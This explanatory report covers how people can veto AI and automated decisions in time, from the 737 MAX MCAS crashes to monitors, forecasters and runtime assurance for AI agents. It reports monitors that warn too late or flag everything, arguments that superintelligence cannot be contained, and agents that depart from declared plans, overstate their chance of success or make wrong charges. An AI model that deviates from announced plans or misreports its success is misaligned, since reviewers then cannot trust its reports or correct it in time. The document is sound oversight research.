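Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly if MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, malfunctioned. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. To stop this, pilots had to use two cutout switches, which disconnected the motor that MCAS used.

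After the two crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's reasoning. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), found that Boeing had assumed pilots would readily recognize the problem and take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls. This was consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also used the phrase "immediate action" without giving a number of seconds.

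Boeing had relied on the crew to respond correctly within 3 seconds, according to findings that AirInsight reproduced from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators. ThePrint described the assumption slightly differently, as one second to recognize the failure and three more to react.

Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it classified the malfunction as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A more serious classification would have required a more rigorous analysis, which investigators thought could have revealed the problems with the design, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

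Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but according to the NTSB, it simulated the nose-down movement without the faulty sensor that could cause it. On the real flights, the same sensor fault also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. These warnings made the failure harder to understand, and the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first.

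MCAS malfunctioned on three flights, and the crews responded differently each time:

- **Lion Air, the flight before the crash.** The crew countered several pushes before the captain used the cutout switches. He switched the motor back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The crew landed safely.
- **Lion Air flight 610, October 2018.** MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered the pushes but did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died.
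- **Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, March 2019.** The crew used the cutout switches after the second push, but the aircraft was still set to point its nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. Shortly before impact, the flight data suggest, the switches were no longer in the cutout position, and MCAS pushed again. All 157 people on board died.

The crew of flight 610 vetoed the system's movements one after another, but they needed to stop the system itself. The Ethiopian crew did stop it, but the aircraft was not in a safe state by then.

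Response time depends on what counts as a response. Both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds to respond, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. But ThePrint reports that even the first crew, whose flight landed safely, needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognize what was happening and halt MCAS. That is 55 times the four seconds ThePrint says Boeing assumed.

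The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop better methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond. Similarly, if a faulty AI agent also sends many error messages to the reviewer who can veto its decisions, the company should include those messages when it measures how long the reviewer takes to respond.

### Slower expert judgements

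A reviewer who has to judge an agent's proposed change to a program, or decide whether a security alert is genuine, may need minutes or hours. They may have to read unfamiliar code, look up records or telephone a colleague, and waiting for an answer alone can take longer than any driver's takeover. None of the driving studies or accident reports above measured such decisions, and there is no sound way to estimate a reviewer's time from a driver's 2.72 seconds. Someone who handles hundreds of cases a day may also tire, or start accepting the machine's output without enough checking.

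Until a company has timed its own reviewers, it can at least test how much its plans depend on slow reviews. In the earlier payments example, the reviewer took 25 minutes to read the invoice and decide. Suppose 25 minutes is the mean and review times are lognormal, with the same σ of 0.6 as in the driving example. Half of reviews then take less than 21 minutes, but one in twenty takes more than 56 minutes and one in a hundred takes more than 84.

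If detection, notification and cancelling always take their usual 8 minutes, the company needs 64 minutes of warning for 95 out of 100 vetoes to arrive in time, before it adds any margin. The earlier calculation, which used a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, gave 49 minutes. Most of the difference comes from the wider spread assumed here, and about 4 minutes come from the skew. The company therefore has to measure how much its reviewers' times vary.

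## What has to be predictable, and the limits on predicting it

People can veto a decision in time only if they get a usable sign early enough. When that sign is a forecast, whoever writes the requirement must specify what is being forecast, because some features of a system's behaviour are much easier to predict than others.

### Three things to predict

A forecast could cover:

- the exact action the system will take
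- the set of actions it could take within a time *T*
- the probability that it will cross a stated limit within *T*.

For a program that pays a household's bills, an exact forecast might be that it will pay the plumber €1,400 at noon on Wednesday. A forecast of its possible actions might be that this week it can pay only the twelve suppliers on a list, and at most €2,000 at a time. A forecast about a limit might be that this week's payments have a 2 percent chance of exceeding the household's budget.

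Chess engines show how much these forecasts can differ in difficulty. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, notes that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not predict its individual moves, only that it would try to win. But anyone who knows the rules can predict that an engine won't move a rook diagonally, and that if it plays White, it will open with one of 20 legal moves. Someone who has studied an engine's games could also estimate how likely it is to lose its queen in the next ten moves.

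Designers of a veto usually need to forecast the system's possible actions or its chance of crossing a limit. If they know the possible actions, they can work out whether the system can do the harm at all, and so whether anyone has to be on duty. They use the chance of crossing a limit to decide when to call the reviewer. The reviewer must see the particular action to veto it, but the system can announce the action after choosing it, so nobody has to predict it. The psychologist Joshua Greene, quoted in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), made a similar point about a walking robot. The person in charge doesn't decide where each foot will land, but accepts the robot's choices as long as they don't conflict with a higher-level command.

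This doesn't work when permitted actions can be harmful. The rules of chess don't help a coach veto losing moves, because losing moves are legal. The coach has to judge the exact move, and a coach who plays worse than the engine may not be able to tell a brilliant sacrifice from a blunder. Similarly, a €1,400 payment to a listed plumber may be for work that nobody did.

Limits are also hard to write down outside a game. Greene observes that someone who asks an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that the employee mustn't murder anyone or spend all the company's money on it. A limit on single actions may not limit their combined effect, since a program that can pay at most €2,000 at a time can still send €20,000 in ten payments. The limit should therefore cover the total paid within *T*.

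Finally, a list of possible actions may be too long to be useful. A chess engine keeps to the rules because its programmers made it consider only legal moves. But if an agent can write and run its own programs, a list of what it could do in the next hour includes almost everything its permissions allow.

### The prediction horizon

The prediction horizon is how far ahead people can forecast a system's behaviour with a stated reliability. Suppose a forecaster has to warn of each harmful action at least *T* minutes before its point of no return, and let *m*(*T*) be the share of harmful actions for which it fails to do so. If the company can tolerate a share ε, the horizon is:

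> *H*(ε) = the longest *T* for which *m*(*T*) ≤ ε

For a veto to work, the horizon must be at least as long as the response time plus the margin. In the earlier payments example, people needed 33 minutes to respond, or 40 with the margin. Suppose tests of a forecaster give these invented results:

| Warning before the payment becomes final | Bad payments missed |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 2% |
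| 40 minutes | 5% |
| 60 minutes | 20% |

If the company accepts missing 5 percent of bad payments, the horizon is 40 minutes, which is just enough. If it accepts only 2 percent, the horizon shrinks to 30 minutes and even a typical veto comes too late. Because the same forecaster produces both horizons, a horizon means little unless its error rate is also given.

The company also has to limit false alarms, because a forecaster could catch every bad payment simply by flagging all payments. If one payment in 1,000 is bad and the forecaster wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones, reviewers get about 50 false alarms for each bad payment. Bad payments also get through when reviewers respond too late. If the forecaster misses 5 percent of bad payments and reviewers are too slow to stop 5 percent of the rest, nearly 10 percent get through.

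Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give a more general definition in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They start from a validity indicator *V*, a measurable outcome such as success or safety. A predictor uses the history up to time *t* to estimate the probability of each value of *V* at time *t* + *h*, where *h* is how far ahead it looks. Unpredictability is then the lowest expected error that any predictor in a chosen family can achieve within a budget *b* of computing power, data or other resources:

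> unpredictability = min over predictors within *b* of E[*S*(forecast of *V* at *t* + *h*, actual outcome)]

*S* is a scoring rule such as the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. Chance sets a minimum error, so if an outcome occurs at random 70 percent of the time, even the best forecast, 0.7, has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Under this definition, the same system can be predictable to a well-funded laboratory and unpredictable to a reviewer with five minutes. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models together with separate models that predict their scores, adapts the definition.

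Zhou and colleagues recommend predicting validity instead of a system's full behaviour. They imagine six self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5 percent of journeys. One fails mainly on winding roads and another in fog, so passengers can tell in advance when to drive themselves. Two of the others have failures that follow no simple pattern with bends or fog. A person can use the predictable systems more safely, even though all six have the same success rate.

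Researchers trained a small separate model to predict which data-formatting tasks GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would get wrong. By rejecting tasks with less than a 1 percent predicted chance of success, they avoided 46 percent of the failures and lost only 1.5 percent of the correct answers. Even so, only 69.2 percent of the remaining answers were correct, up from 55.2 percent without rejection.

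### How well people predict AI

In *Human control redressed*, Kandul and colleagues tested how well people could predict the success of an AI and of a human. They asked 119 students to play 30 rounds of Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags. The students landed successfully only 10.5 percent of the time. They then watched between half and three-quarters of each of 40 recorded attempts, 20 by an AI and 20 by a human operator, and predicted whether each would succeed. The researchers chose recordings in which the AI and the human succeeded equally often, and paid the students for correct predictions.

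These are the results for the students who knew which operator they were watching:

| Share predicted correctly | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed landings | 54.2% | 65.9% |

Other students, who didn't know which operator they were watching, showed a similar gap, so the researchers attribute the gap to how the AI flew. People usually steadied the ship above the landing area and then came down. The AI tended to steer outside the flags first and then slide along the ground to the middle.

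A veto depends mainly on foreseeing failures. The students who knew they were watching the AI foresaw 54 percent of its failures, but they also expected failure in 38 percent of its successful landings. Overall, they were right about 59 percent of the time. Someone who always answered "success" would have been right 60 percent of the time but would have foreseen none of the failures.

The students didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. Better players were more confident in their predictions, but no more accurate. If this holds elsewhere, a company that picks its most skilled employee as a reviewer may get someone who is more confident but no better at predicting what the AI will do.

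The students were new to the game, and nobody told them after each prediction whether it was right. A reviewer who sees the results every day might improve. The task also matters. Kandul and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that people predict image classifiers well but do much worse with AI in complex strategy games. Zhou and colleagues report that people's ratings of a question's difficulty predict language models' errors well, but that people make poor use of difficulty as a clue when they look for errors themselves.

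### Forecasts for current models and agents

Software can predict some of AI's successes and failures better than people do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced 18 scales for rating what a task demands. A predictor built on these ratings predicted AI performance well on new questions, including ones from benchmarks it was not trained on.

Researchers often measure predictions of whether an agent will succeed by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success receives a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.841 for a predictor that used only the properties of the task. That is within the range reported for predictors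 that monitor the agent as it works.

This result offers limited support for a veto, because a forecast from the task alone only identifies hard tasks, on which any run is more likely to fail. The forecast is available before the agent starts, so it gives plenty of warning, but a reviewer can't use it to tell whether the agent is going wrong in a particular run. A predictor based on the agent's behavior may get most of its score from recognizing hard tasks too.

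Signals from the run itself may come too late. *Last Step Matters* (2026) examined three kinds of uncertainty measure: the confidence an agent states, the probabilities it assigns to its words, and the agreement between repeated answers. It concludes that early uncertainty can't predict failure on long tasks. Agents often abandon one line of search and start another, which makes prediction harder. A measure that detects failure at the end may still help if a reviewer can check the result before anything takes effect, but not with actions the agent has already taken.

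Agents also predict their own success poorly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22 percent of the time predicted they would succeed 77 percent of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant.

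*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements, from 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 that ran every task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks: GAIA, which covers general assistant tasks such as web research, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Newer models' stated confidence matched their actual success rates better than older models' did. On τ-bench it was also a better guide to which tasks would succeed and which would fail, but on GAIA it did not noticeably improve in this respect. A reviewer needs to know which tasks will fail, and an agent's stated confidence can match an overall success rate of 80 percent without showing which tasks are in the other 20 percent.

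Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They chose similar types of action from one run to the next but varied the order. This fits the chess example, because the types of action were more predictable than their exact order.

Most of these studies predict whether an agent will complete its task, but an agent can cross a limit while completing a task, or fail without doing harm. Rabanser and colleagues also counted breaches of stated rules on τ-bench. Recent leading models committed far fewer, and severe breaches were rare. The most common breach was a wrong charge or refund, which a payments reviewer would have to catch.

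### Arguments that prediction is impossible

Some researchers argue that some limits on prediction would remain even with better forecasters. Yampolskiy gives a short proof about superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

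The proof concerns exact actions. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make statistical forecasts, and that they may predict the outcome of a system's actions more confidently than the actions themselves. The proof also doesn't account for how long a prediction takes. Someone who is bad at chess could work out a chess engine's next move by following its code by hand, but this could take centuries, which is too slow for a veto.

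Yampolskiy also discusses "cognitive uncontainability", a more serious problem for forecasts of possible actions. A system may use facts that people don't know to find options nobody imagined, so the designers' list of actions may omit the one that matters. This can't happen within the rules of chess, but it could when an agent deals with people, whose psychology is complicated and only partly understood. The risk is smaller where people know the domain well. In an example Yampolskiy quotes, even an extremely smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals.

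Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, base their argument on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm detector would have to do exactly this:

1. Suppose there is a program called Harm that always gives a correct answer to whether running any program *R* on any data *D* will harm people.
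2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then runs a routine that harms people.
3. If *T* finishes, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful routine. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there. So HaltHarm harms people exactly when *T* finishes.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. If the answer is yes, *T* finishes; if it is no, *T* runs forever.
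5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Turing proved this impossible, so Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program on any input. Under that assumption, no procedure can always block the system when it would do harm and always let it act when it would not.

Others have made similar arguments. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) had already applied the halting problem to weapons. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* combines the halting problem with Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably.

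The proof rules out a checker that works for every program, always answers and never makes a mistake. A company that wants a veto can give up one of these properties. Alfonseca and colleagues say that approximate methods could work with an error rate that is small but never zero. A checker could also answer "don't know", and the company could hold those actions for a person to review. This would delay some harmless payments, so it falls short of their definition of containment, but most companies could accept the delay.

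*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, argues against requiring the checker to work for every program. It points out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet mathematicians have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers likewise need to check only particular programs, and they can write those programs to be easier to check.

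The two sides disagree about whether a very capable AI needs to run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues think that the restrictions required for formal verification (mathematical proof about a program) would make an AI too narrow to help with epidemics or poverty. CSER replies that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary, so designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. But an agent that writes and runs its own code could run arbitrary programs unless its designers restrict the code. CSER concedes that complex systems may be very hard to predict in practice.

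### What a time limit changes

A veto requires a forecast for only a limited time, which considerably weakens the halting argument. If HaltHarm must stop after a million steps, a checker can run it for that many steps in a safe simulation and see whether it reaches the harmful routine. For a known program, a known input and a fixed number of steps, a computer can always determine whether the program reaches such a routine.

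*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network already halts, because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. If the input has *L* bits, a checker could in principle try all 2^*L* inputs and check every output against a rule.

An agent can lose this guarantee because it runs the network in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the system an objective in which the penalty for continuing grows until it exceeds any possible reward.

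Even so, the check can take far too long. A message of 38 ordinary characters has about 300 bits, which allows roughly 2 × 10^90 different inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that checking takes about 2^80 steps rather than 2^1,000,000. At a billion steps a second, 2^80 steps would take one computer about 38 million years.

Simulating only the situation the agent is in is much faster, but the simulation has to run ahead of the agent. Suppose a company wants to know what its agent will do in the next 60 minutes. A simulation running at the agent's speed would reach a bad payment just as the agent makes it. At three times that speed, it would cover the hour in 20 minutes, leaving experts 40 minutes to veto a payment that becomes final at the end of the hour. But the company also has to simulate the emails, prices and people the agent will encounter, and a single unexpected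 reply may lead the real agent to act differently from the simulated one.

The only way to predict exactly what some programs will do is to run them. However, Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found simpler models that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of some such systems without the small-scale details. It may therefore be possible to predict whether a system will stay within a limit, even without predicting its exact behaviour.

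Melo and colleagues also propose a filter that checks each output against a rule before release and replaces any that break it with a harmless one. This avoids testing every input, but it takes extra time, can make the system less accurate and requires someone to define the rule. Halting doesn't make a system safe, because a program can send a company's money to a fraudster and halt a second later.

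### Whether predictability costs performance

Requiring a system's exact actions to be foreseeable can severely limit what it can do. A game-playing program that made only moves its programmer could foresee would play no better than the programmer. Zhou and colleagues note that people often use AI because it produces things they didn't expect. They also cite a competition in which AI agents took simulated animal-intelligence tests, where the entry Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

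But simpler or weaker systems don't always fail more predictably. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every picture "cat". Anyone can predict its output, but predicting its mistakes requires working out which pictures show cats, which was the original task. At the other extreme, a system that always succeeds is perfectly predictable in the sense that matters to its users, because they know its output will be correct.

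Some recent measurements also suggest that capability and predictability can improve together. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that more capable models behaved more coherently across different settings, so predicting them took less information about each setting. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, calibration and safety generally improved with model size, and models that reason before answering were generally more reliable. But over the 24 months of model releases tested, overall reliability improved far less than accuracy.

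Limits on what a system may do usually reduce its usefulness less than requiring exact predictability does, because the system can still choose among the actions they allow. If an agent has to ask before paying more than €2,000, a legitimate €8,000 invoice may wait until the afternoon, but the agent can still handle invoices of €2,000 or less in any order.

A company choosing between two agents should count the failures that get past its reviewers. Suppose one agent makes 50 bad payments per 1,000 and gives no sign of which they will be. Another makes 100, but a forecaster flags 90 of them early enough for reviewers to veto them. Only 10 bad payments get through with the second agent, so it is the safer choice even though it makes twice as many mistakes. If the same warnings arrive after the payments are final, all 100 get through.

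## Ways to get warning before a system acts

A company that needs 40 minutes of warning can try to get it in four ways. It can calculate what the system is able to do next, estimate from past runs what the system will probably do, have the system announce its steps, or have the system ask when it is unsure. Some of these methods give software enough time to act but give a person none.

### Calculating what the system can reach

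Reachability analysis calculates every state a system could get into within a given time, whatever decisions it makes. If none of those states is harmful, nobody has to intervene during that time. The method suits machines that move according to known equations, because it covers all their decisions, good or bad, without having to predict them.

Engineers often combine it with a design called Simplex. A complex controller that nobody has verified runs the machine most of the time, while a monitor checks where the machine is heading. Before the machine leaves the region in which a simple, trusted backup controller can still keep it safe, a switch hands control to the backup. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying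 into the ground, the backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula, which in words is:

> action = the main controller's choice, if the predicted next state is in the safe region; otherwise the backup's choice

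Suppose a driverless truck is heading straight for a wall at a distance *d*. Its speed is *v*, its engine can speed it up by at most *a*, and its brakes slow it by *b*. The monitor checks every *t* seconds. Because the main controller might accelerate as hard as possible until the next check, the monitor leaves it in charge only if:

> *d* ≥ *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b*

The first two terms are the distance the truck could cover before the next check, and the last is its braking distance from the speed it could have reached by then. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 5 m/s² and a check every half second, the total is 10.25 + 44.1, or about 54 metres, and the backup brakes if the wall is closer than that.

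No one could veto a decision in that half second. People have time to decide what to do once the truck has stopped, because a stationary truck is in a safe state, meaning one it can stay in without causing harm.

To give a person 10 seconds before the backup has to brake, the designer sets *t* to 10. In that time the truck could cover 300 metres and reach 40 m/s, and it would then need another 160 metres to stop, so the alarm must sound 460 metres from the wall. But a truck that stays at 20 m/s doesn't have to brake until 21 seconds after that alarm. The alarm comes so early only because the truck might accelerate. If a limiter holds the truck to 25 m/s, the alarm distance falls to about 306 metres, so restricting what a system can do also makes the warnings about it more precise.

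The calculation depends on accurate figures. On a wet road where the brakes slow the truck at only 3 m/s², it needs 67 metres to stop, so if the backup starts braking 54 metres from the wall, the truck hits it at about 31 km/h. Cautious figures prevent this but make the backup take over more often. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, observe that the main controller's freedom depends on how tightly engineers can certify the region from which the backup can recover. Their design calculates this region while the robot is driving and switches between several backups. It stayed safe when they injected faults.

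A payments agent has no equations of motion, but some of its limits work in the same way. If the bank lets it send at most €2,000 a minute, it can't send more than €20,000 in less than ten minutes. Its nearest equivalent to braking is holding all further payments. However, reachability gives no warning of a harmful payment within those limits.

Engineers who lack reliable equations can learn the signs of danger from data. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) trained a monitor on sets of 50 simulated flights that ended in failure, then tested it on 500 more. The share of failures it missed stayed below a limit chosen in advance, which is guaranteed only if later flights resemble the earlier ones. But the researchers set the alert for a quarter of a second before failure. The fastest average response time in the driving studies was 0.69 seconds, so only an automatic backup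 could use such a warning.

### Estimating the risk from past runs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that learns how an agent usually behaves. In their example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor works in three steps:

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
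2. Software counts how often past runs moved from one state to another. If a robot in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 moves, the model gives that move a probability of about 17 percent.
3. While the robot works, the monitor calculates the probability that it will stay safe from its current state onwards, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

The threshold determines how early the warning comes. Suppose a robot that has left the stove on has a 20 percent chance of returning in any given minute. The chance that it stays away for all ten minutes is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. After five minutes away, the chance that it stays away for the other five is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. These invented figures give the following results:

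| Intervene when the chance of staying safe is below | Warning before the rule is broken | Alarms per 1,000 departures | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 minute | 134 | 20% |
| 70% | 5 minutes | 328 | 67% |
| 90% | 10 minutes | 1,000 | 89% |

Every setting catches every violation. Ten minutes of warning causes so many false alarms because the robot has only just left at that point, and nothing yet distinguishes the departures that will end badly from the rest.

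Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested their monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and uses no language model. They ran seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, and measured false alarms on separate safe drives:

| Threshold | Average warning, by scenario | Safe drives flagged |
|---|---|---|
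| 30% | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The monitor warned of every violation at all three thresholds. At 70 percent it also flagged every safe drive, so its warnings did not distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones. At 30 percent it raised no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning was shorter than a second. In one of these, a left turn that ended in a collision, the warning grew from 0.34 seconds at 30 percent to 23.87 seconds at 70 percent. The average driver in the takeover studies needed 2.72 seconds. In this scenario, only the 70 percent threshold, which flagged every drive, gave that driver enough time.

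Wang and colleagues also tested household tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older language model. They report no warning times for these tests, in which software, not a person, intervened. Without the monitor, 41 percent of runs were unsafe and 59 percent completed the task. When the monitor halted the agent at a 90 percent threshold, unsafe runs fell to 3 percent, but completed tasks also fell, to 10 percent. When the monitor instead added a warning to the agent's instructions, 14 percent of runs were unsafe and 48 percent completed the task.

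The method assumes that the future depends only on the current state, so if the expert leaves out a relevant fact, such as a pan of oil on the stove, the probabilities will be wrong. The method also needs many past runs. Wang and colleagues used 30 per scenario, but they calculate that a formal guarantee would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and up to about 100,000 for some household tasks.

### Language models as forecasters

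A monitor can use a language model to predict what an action will lead to, instead of counting past moves. *SafePred* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, predicting short-term and long-term risks. *JANUS* (2026) trains a model on simulated runs to predict unsafe outcomes before a run ends.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the general approach on digital office work and simulated household tasks. Agents worked without forecasts, with forecasts they could choose to consult, or with forecasts that could block an action until the agent revised it.

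Optional forecasts helped little. Without forecasts, the agent running on the model Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.8 out of 100 for keeping within its permissions on the office tasks. It scored 73.4 when it could consult forecasts and 85.1 when forecasts could block its actions. Blocking raised the office score for all four models tested. On the household tasks, it raised the share of confirmed safe successes from 20 to 33 percent for one model but lowered it for the other three. Blocking also made the office tasks use about six times as much text processing.

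The researchers then had seven models forecast whether later actions in recorded runs would be risky, up to six actions ahead. Several models caught far fewer risky actions when forecasting more than one action ahead. Their overall accuracy often stayed high, because most actions are harmless and a model that predicts "safe" is usually right. If an agent acts every few seconds, a forecast that is reliable only one action ahead gives a person almost no time to respond.

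A better safety score doesn't prove that the forecasts were good, either, because an agent that can do very little also breaks few rules. When Zhao and colleagues inverted the forecasts for the Qwen agent, its score for staying within its permissions rose to 90.1, but its score for completing tasks fell from 82.4 to 13.7.

Other monitors look for the moment when a run goes wrong. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to follow several cooperating agents step by step and raise an alarm at the first decisive error. It raised false alarms on 2.4 percent of good runs and identified the exact step of the error in 59.5 percent of bad ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general-purpose model, identified the step in 54.0 percent of bad runs but raised false alarms on 43.2 percent of good ones. Both models flag an error after an agent has made it, so an expert would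 have time to veto a payment that comes ten steps after a misread invoice, but not a payment that is itself the error.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such judgements match the moment when a task is lost. The researchers took 47 failed runs of a programming agent, restarted the agent many times from different points in each run, and recorded how often it still succeeded. They defined the point of no return as the point where they could be confident that the chance of success had fallen below 15 percent, so it concerns failure at the task, not harm.

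Four language models then read the complete runs and marked the first mistake. They named a step in 162 answers. In 43 of these, the step came after the point of no return, and in only 7 was it the step where the chance of success fell most. The two newest models also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A monitor that reads along as the agent works would have less information than these models, which saw the whole run.

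*PrefixGuard* (2026) lets its user choose how far ahead to warn. Across 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon, it missed more failures when set to warn further ahead. Nobody has yet measured how it performs on unseen tasks or agents.

### Announcing a plan

An agent that states its steps before it starts can give much longer warning than any of these monitors. In the earlier payments example, people need 33 minutes to respond, or 40 with the margin, and a payment becomes final 15 minutes after the agent submits it. If the agent announces six steps of five minutes each and submits the payment at the start of the sixth, the company gets 40 minutes. But if the agent skips two of the earlier steps, even harmless ones, the payment becomes final after 30 minutes, and a typical veto arrives three minutes too late.

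Agents often depart from their plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write a plan and then do the task with the plan in view but not enforced. Software checked whether the agent carried out the stated steps in order, ignoring any extra actions in between. Between 12 and 68 percent of runs passed, depending on the model and the type of task.

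Agents were least likely to keep to long plans. On a set of web-browsing tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73 percent of its shortest plans, 39 percent of those with four or five steps and 6 percent of those with more than ten. These figures are rough because people can often disagree about whether an agent has followed a step. Two people who checked 100 of the household runs agreed with each other only slightly more often than with the software.

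Agents also depart from plans that people give them. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs in which agents repaired software. In most runs, the agents had a plan to follow: find the fault, reproduce it, fix it and test the fix. Some models followed the plan closely, while others skipped steps or changed their order. Compliance was 13 percent lower on a harder set of tasks. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and helped the agents fix more faults.

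Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake. Liu and colleagues found faults that agents repaired only when they had no plan, in some cases because the plan required a test first and the agent wrote a bad one. Pausing the agent at every departure would have stopped most runs in Oota and colleagues' experiment at least once, often for no good reason.

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) is about as strict, instructing a judging model to count any omitted step as a failure to follow the plan, whether or not it affected the result. This may suit an evaluation after the run, but a trigger for pausing a live agent should compare only the details that matter to the reviewer, such as who gets the money, how much and when. If the agent tries to pay a different amount, the payment software can block the payment, require a new announcement and restart the 40 minutes.

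A company can also have software take the agent through its plan one step at a time, which fixes the order of the steps and may improve the work. On simulated household tasks, Oota and colleagues raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 48 to 84 percent by having software break the task into parts and assign them in order. A method that carried out several plans and kept the best result reached 92 percent. That method only makes sense where the agent can start again, which it can't do after paying a supplier.

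Even if an agent follows its plan exactly, the plan may not give the reviewer enough information. "Pay invoice 4471" is an accurate announcement even if the invoice is fraudulent, so the agent has to attach the evidence a reviewer would need to judge the invoice.

### Asking when unsure

An agent could also warn people by stopping to ask when it is unsure. This helps with a veto only if the agent is unsure early enough and about the right actions.

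*Last Step Matters* tested how early measures of uncertainty can signal a wrong answer, using five language models on difficult research questions. At the end of a run, the agents' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. Halfway through, no measure of uncertainty did better than 0.60 on average, and none reached 0.70 even 90 percent of the way through. The paper attributes this partly to agents switching from one line of search to another, which happened at least once in 87 percent of runs on one set of questions, and 8.5 times per run on average.

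This kind of signal is therefore most useful when an agent does all its reading first and takes one important action at the end. The agent can ask a person just before that action, when its confidence is most informative. The person gets no advance warning, but the agent can wait for an answer.

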